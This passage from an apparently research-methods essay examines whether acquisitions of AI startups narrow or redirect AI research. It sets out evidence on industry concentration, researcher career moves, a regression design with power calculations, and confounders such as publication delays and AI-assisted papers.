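Rising costs may also explain the narrowing. According to Ahmed and Wahed, the computing power used for AI had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with every two years before. They cite an estimate that training the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million, at a time when the world's largest university robotics laboratory had a yearly budget of $90 million. Any organisation facing such costs can afford few large experiments, so it has a reason to choose methods that have already worked.

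Universities specialise in basic research in drug development, but they cannot easily avoid these costs by doing the same in AI. The researcher Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that AI does not divide neatly into separate parts, because new functions have to build on a whole existing model. But cost alone does not explain why companies, which have the most computing power, published less varied research than universities. A good test would be to give randomly chosen academics free computing power. If they used it for the same methods as everyone else, lack of access had not kept them from trying alternatives.

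Companies may also enter fields that have already converged. Language processing and computer vision accounted for 58% of the company-funded papers that Gnewuch and Ruas found, and deep learning succeeded early in both. A company looking for usable technology would choose such fields even if its money had no effect on their direction.

The direct effect of adding more company papers is probably small. Suppose deep learning makes up 70% of papers that involve companies and 50% of the rest. If companies' share of all papers doubled from 10% to 20%, deep learning's share of the field would rise only from 52% to 54%. Companies would have to influence other researchers to cause a larger shift.

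Companies might narrow AI research through the attention their papers receive. In the arXiv data, papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic, year and the number of institutions. But researchers can cite a paper without changing direction because of it. Someone already working on transformers would cite an important transformer paper anyway. Path dependence could also keep researchers on the leading method without pressure from any company.

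Together, the studies give good evidence that AI research has concentrated on deep learning, moderate evidence that company research is narrower than other AI research, and weak evidence that companies caused the field to narrow.

These studies provide even less evidence about acquisitions, because none of them measures deals. Several measure corporate involvement, but a startup's papers count as corporate both before and after a larger company buys it, so an acquisition can leave the corporate share of papers unchanged even if the buyer redirects every researcher. That share can also rise without any acquisition, because companies hire more graduates.

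The figures can still serve as a baseline for judging a particular deal. Interpretability's share of conference safety papers fell by 23 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, so a similar fall in an acquired safety team's output would be only weak evidence that the buyer had redirected the team.

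## Signs of redirected research in papers, patents and careers

Outsiders rarely see a buyer decide to stop or redirect a line of research, but they can look for signs of the decision in papers, patents, software and researchers' careers. One sign is usually not enough to show what happened, because a team that stops publishing may have ended its work or continued it in secret. The table shows the combination of signs to expect under each explanation.

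| Explanation | Papers on the team's old topic | Researchers' careers | Patents, software and products | When the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination: the work ends | Stop | Authors leave or switch topics | Stop too | Soon after the deal |
| Absorption: the buyer carries the work on | Continue under the buyer's name | Authors join the buyer and keep their specialty | The buyer's products start to use the method | After the deal |
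| Secrecy: the work continues unpublished | Stop or become rare | Authors stay in similar jobs | Continue | After the deal, or after new publication rules |
| Catering: the team adapts to a likely buyer | Become more similar to the buyer's work | Little change | Fit the buyer's products better | Before the deal |
| Spread: departing authors take the work elsewhere | Continue at new employers | Authors leave and keep their specialty | Other companies adopt the technology | As authors leave |

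A terminated project is consistent with both a killer acquisition and a slack acquisition, and an observer can tell the two apart only by comparing many deals. A single deal can also produce several of these patterns. If a third of a team joins the buyer and the rest scatter, the research may be both absorbed and spread, so it is better to classify each researcher's path than to give the whole deal one label.

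### What happens when AI researchers join large companies

The closest existing studies of AI follow researchers who changed jobs rather than teams that were acquired. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US payroll data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Earlier work, such as *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), tracked researchers through their papers, so it could not follow people who stopped publishing, who matter most here.

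Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for companies with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after moving, those who had joined companies wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents than expected from the comparison group. Both groups had changed jobs, so the disruption of moving does not explain the difference.

This looks like secrecy, but only part of the unpublished work shows up in patents. The chance that a researcher published anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, while the chance of obtaining a patent rose by only 6 points, which is a 530% increase because few of these researchers had patents to begin with. Many people who stopped publishing therefore don't appear in the patent record either, though some of them may still have been doing research.

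Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, come closer to measuring research direction. They matched about 150,000 computer scientists to public job histories and compared those who moved to one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the company group published 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers on other computer science subjects, relative to the university group. A researcher who would otherwise have published ten papers of each kind would instead publish 5.4 on AI and 3.5 on other subjects, so AI's share of their papers would rise from 50% to 61%.

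The fall was largest at general AI and computer vision conferences, and smallest in language processing. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that secrecy caused most of the general decline. They speculate that the fall was smaller in language processing because companies moved researchers toward a subject where their computing power and data gave them an advantage. This explanation is hard to test because they sorted papers by conference.

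Researchers can change conferences without changing topics. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) separates the two changes and finds that language processing researchers published less at AAAI and IJCAI, two broad AI conferences, almost entirely because they sent the same kinds of work elsewhere. A drop in papers at those conferences is therefore weak evidence that researchers abandoned a subject.

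An acquisition probably affects publishing less than a researcher's move from a university to a company, because startup researchers already work for a company. The best parallel evidence on acquisitions again comes from drug development. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions. Retention fell by 13.5% and citation-weighted patent output by 35%. Output fell more among inventors who stayed with the buyer, particularly those whose expertise was closely tied to the acquired company. Inventors whose expertise matched the buyer's existing research tended to remain more productive. A study of AI acquisitions therefore has to distinguish similarity in the two companies' expertise from competition between their products.

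### Building a sample of AI teams

A study of AI deals would begin by listing acquisitions and license-and-hire deals and recording the type of each. Press reports leave out many small deals, but job histories can reveal some of them. For instance, if five researchers from the same startup join the same company within three months, the two firms may have made an unannounced deal. The list should also include deals that companies negotiated and then abandoned.

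The next step is to list each team's members before the deal and track them wherever they go. Company names are unreliable for this because databases often replace the original name after a sale, as Cunningham and colleagues found with drug projects. Many AI papers on arXiv have no usable affiliation. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) divides these papers between universities and companies in proportions estimated from a checked sample for each year. That improves the totals for the field, but it cannot show which papers a particular team wrote.

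Tracking people's careers also leaves gaps in the data. Ederer and colleagues searched public CVs for the staff of 932 acquired startups, but could reliably identify only 606 of the companies. The missing startups may differ from the rest, for example by having fewer employees.

The researchers would then classify every paper by subject and purpose, using its text. The people or language models classifying the papers should not see the authors, their employer or the date, because knowing about a deal could influence their judgement. Strauss and colleagues did part of this by having a language model pick out safety and reliability papers. Classifying papers by conference instead would not work. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between a paper's main topic and where it appeared, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

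Researchers should score product overlap using documents from before the deal. If a startup's product pages and technical documents describe ten uses, and the buyer already sells products for six of them, the overlap is 0.6. A separate score should measure how similar the two companies' research is. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) offers a model for this, since it compares papers by the specific entities they mention and by their meaning.

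The documents should be at least two years older than the deal, since a startup that hoped to sell may have adapted its work by the time it found a buyer. Scoring the startup again, by comparing its work from just before the deal with the same old documents from the buyer, would show whether it had catered to the buyer. With newer documents from the buyer, the similarity could rise because the buyer had moved toward the startup.

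Finally, each acquired team needs comparison teams of similar size, age, subject and recent growth. Each comparison team is assigned the deal date of the acquired team it matches and an overlap score with that team's buyer. Collapsed deals provide a second comparison, because a buyer wanted those teams too. They are most useful when the collapse was unrelated to the target's research. For example, Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of the chipmaker NXP in 2018 because it could not get approval from China. Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI, possibly because of its own research plans, so it is a weaker comparison.

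### The equation

The study can then estimate how the number of papers on the team's old topic changes:

log E(Papersᵢₜ) = β (Acquiredᵢ × Afterᵢₜ × Overlapᵢ) + γ₁ (Acquiredᵢ × Afterᵢₜ) + γ₂ (Afterᵢₜ × Overlapᵢ) + γ₃ Afterᵢₜ + aᵢ + bₖₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E(Papersᵢₜ) | Expected number of papers on the old topic by members of team i in year t |
| Acquiredᵢ | 1 if a company bought or hired the team, otherwise 0 |
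| Afterᵢₜ | 1 in the years after the deal, or after the matched team's deal, otherwise 0 |
| Overlapᵢ | Overlap with the buyer's products, from 0 to 1 |
| β | Extra effect of a deal when overlap is complete |
| γ₁ | Effect of a deal when there is no overlap |
| γ₂ | Extra change that overlap brings to teams without a deal |
| γ₃ | Change after the date among teams with neither a deal nor overlap |
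| aᵢ | Fixed differences between teams |
| bₖₜ | Changes that affect everyone working on topic k in year t |

In the original drug equation, only acquired projects had overlap scores. Here the comparison teams have them too, so γ₂ can account for any general decline in research that competes with large companies.

If β were −0.3, a team with an overlap of 0.6 would publish 16% fewer papers than it would after a purchase without overlap (exp(−0.3 × 0.6) = 0.84). The other deal coefficient, γ₁, could be positive or negative. As Yue (2023) explains in *I, Google*, a company can push researchers toward applied problems, but it can also give them money, data and engineers they could not get otherwise.

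This equation measures the amount of research on the old topic. To measure direction, the researchers could add the logarithm of the team's total papers to the right-hand side with its coefficient fixed at 1. The other coefficients would then describe the topic's share of the team's output. This version would drop years in which a team published nothing, so the study should report both.

Deals also take place in different years, which makes teams harder to compare. A team acquired in 2022 is a poor comparison for one acquired in 2024, because the earlier team may still be reacting to its own deal. Akcigit and colleagues avoided a similar problem with a "stacked" design, which builds a separate comparison for each year in which people moved.

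A fall in papers on a topic could mean that the research ended or that it became secret. Running the same equation on patents, software releases and job descriptions would help to tell which. All three should fall if the research ended, but patents and jobs devoted to the topic should not fall if it became secret.

### How many deals would be enough

Suppose a team publishes 20 papers in the two years before a deal and its output then falls by 23.4%, to 15.3 papers, while a comparison team of the same size publishes 20 in both periods. The 23.4% comes from the overlapping drug projects and is only an illustration here, since nobody knows whether deals affect AI papers in the same way.

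On the logarithmic scale, the effect is log(15.3/20) − log(20/20) = −0.267. A Poisson model, the usual starting point for counts, assumes that a count varies by chance with a variance equal to its average. The variance of its logarithm is then roughly 1 divided by the count, so the variance of the estimated effect is

1/20 + 1/15.3 + 1/20 + 1/20 ≈ 0.215.

The standard error for a single deal is the square root of this, 0.46, which is larger than the effect. So even a researcher with a complete record of one team's papers could not distinguish a fall of this size from chance.

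Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of deals they need is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.215/0.267² ≈ 24.

Publication counts vary more than a Poisson model assumes, because one project can produce several papers at once. If the variance were three times what the model assumes, the study would need about 72 deals.

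Those numbers are enough to detect a fall in papers among acquired teams, but not to show that overlap caused it. Estimating β requires comparing deals with and without overlap. If a quarter of deals overlap, roughly as in the drug data, and only those reduce the number of papers, the study would need about 125 deals under the Poisson assumption and about 375 with three times the variance.

Few AI startups publish 20 papers in two years. The Stanford study described by 许 found 2,077 papers led by 317 AI companies between 1998 and 2025, an average of fewer than seven per company over its whole existence. If the teams in the example published 5 papers instead of 20, the number of deals needed would rise from 24 to about 95. A practical study would therefore need to focus on startups that do a lot of research, and probably count technical reports and software as well as papers.

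Larger effects are much easier to detect. Under the Poisson assumption, detecting a 46% fall, like the one Miserocchi and colleagues found in AI papers, would require only about half a dozen deals. Researchers may therefore soon be able to tell whether acquired AI teams publish far less, long before they can tell whether competition with the buyer is the reason.

### Rising fields and teams at their peak

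Companies tend to buy into fields that are already growing, and researchers move into those fields even when no deal is involved. According to Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), a preprint by Lu and colleagues suggests that major AI breakthroughs draw researchers toward the winning approach. A team that moves to language models after being acquired may be following this wider trend.

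Buyers also look for teams that have just done well. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose papers were accepted by the AI conference ICLR with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a large technology company over the next three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. If buyers of startups respond to success in the same way, part of the later decline may be a return to the startup's usual output. For example, if a startup usually publishes 14 papers in two years but attracts a buyer after publishing 20, its output will fall by 30% when it returns to its usual rate, even if the purchase has no effect.

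To check for this, the study should cover at least four or five years before each deal and match teams on growth as well as size. Job advertisements are another check. If companies that made no acquisitions also began advertising for more language-model researchers, the whole field was probably moving toward language models.

### When companies publish less for other reasons

Acquired teams may publish less because companies in general are publishing less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2026) finds that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences has dropped notably since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may be turning to their own publication channels.

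Contracts can also restrict publication without an acquisition. In October 2026, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets. An independent testing group under such a contract could publish less than usual, which would make it a misleading comparison for an acquired group.

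The most useful check is to compare the acquired team with the buyer's existing researchers on the same subject. Both groups face the same publication rules, so company policy is a likely explanation if their papers decline equally. If only the acquired team's papers decline, the buyer is more likely to have redirected the team.

Other records can show whether unpublished work continues. A buyer that keeps advertising for interpretability researchers has probably not abandoned interpretability, even if the acquired team no longer publishes. New interpretability patents or software updates would support the same conclusion. However, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that companies may release code only when it no longer gives them an advantage, so software is a selective record.

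Model documentation, which describes how a developer trained and tested a model, has similar gaps. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship model, and Google was late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford University (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. A mention of the acquired team's method in a buyer's documentation is good evidence that the work survived, but the method may still be in use even if the documentation omits it.

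### Papers that fit two directions

Because an interpretability paper may serve both safety and capabilities, researchers should run the analysis once with a strict definition of safety and once with a broad one. They can also look at how the buyer used the work. If the buyer's model documentation mentions an interpretability method only in the safety tests, the purpose was probably safety. If the buyer also used the method to choose training data, it served capabilities too.

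Whether a study detects a change in research topics can also depend on how narrowly it defines them. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* found that authors who moved to other conferences worked on almost the same mix of broad subfields as those who stayed, but it found a noticeable shift in topics when it sorted papers into 50 narrower groups. A study of deals should therefore use both broad and narrow categories. A change that appears only in the narrow ones may mean that the team moved to a neighbouring problem rather than leaving the field.

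### Delays between research and publication

A paper can appear after a deal even though the team finished the research before it. ICLR usually takes submissions in October or November for a conference the following April or May. If a company buys a startup in January, the papers the startup's team presents there that spring can't be used to judge the buyer's influence. Internal review can delay papers further, as at Google DeepMind.

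The study should date each paper by its first submission or preprint, and repeat the analysis without the first year after the deal. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, which reveals projects that might never appear in a count of published papers. Public software projects give more precise timing because they usually record the date of every change, so they could show a team abandoning a tool within weeks.

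### Papers written with AI

A journal editorial, *AI in transplantation*, cites an estimate that language models had modified the text of up to 22% of computer science abstracts. Most of this may be editing, but AI can also produce whole papers. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a team submitted AI-generated papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' cooperation, then withdrew them after review.

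Such tools distort the estimate if some teams use them more than others, but not if they raise everyone's output by the same percentage. Suppose independent teams go from 20 papers to 26 with the help of AI, while an acquired team stays at 20 because its new owner reviews every paper strictly. Compared with them, the acquired team would appear to have lost 23% of its output, even though it had done as much research as before.

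Paper counts can change for reasons unrelated to any deal. According to *AI, libraries, and literacy*, a surge of low-quality manuscripts linked to AI tools led arXiv to suspend submissions of review articles, which would cause a sudden drop in the count. One check is to leave review articles out of every year's count. Another is to count only papers that come with their own experiments, data or code. AI editing can also make different authors' wording more alike, so overlap scores should compare the methods and uses described, not the style.

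### Comparison teams that react to the deal

A deal can affect both the team being studied and the team it is compared with. For example, any supplier that took over the business Scale AI lost after Meta's investment would have gained work for reasons connected to the deal. Comparing Scale with that supplier would count the supplier's gain as part of Scale's loss.

Researchers who leave an acquired team can join a comparison team. This is likely in AI because a few companies hire many of the same people. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki data reported by Fortune. If one of these companies served as the comparison for a DeepMind team, work that had only moved between them would look like a loss at DeepMind and growth at the other company.

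The study should therefore repeat the analysis without comparison teams that supply, compete with or hired from either company in the deal. Rivals' job advertisements can help identify other teams that reacted to the deal, for example by suddenly hiring for the acquired team's specialty. If the estimate changes greatly without these teams, the original comparison was unreliable. But the teams least affected by a deal often work on quite different problems, so few of the remaining teams may resemble the acquired one.
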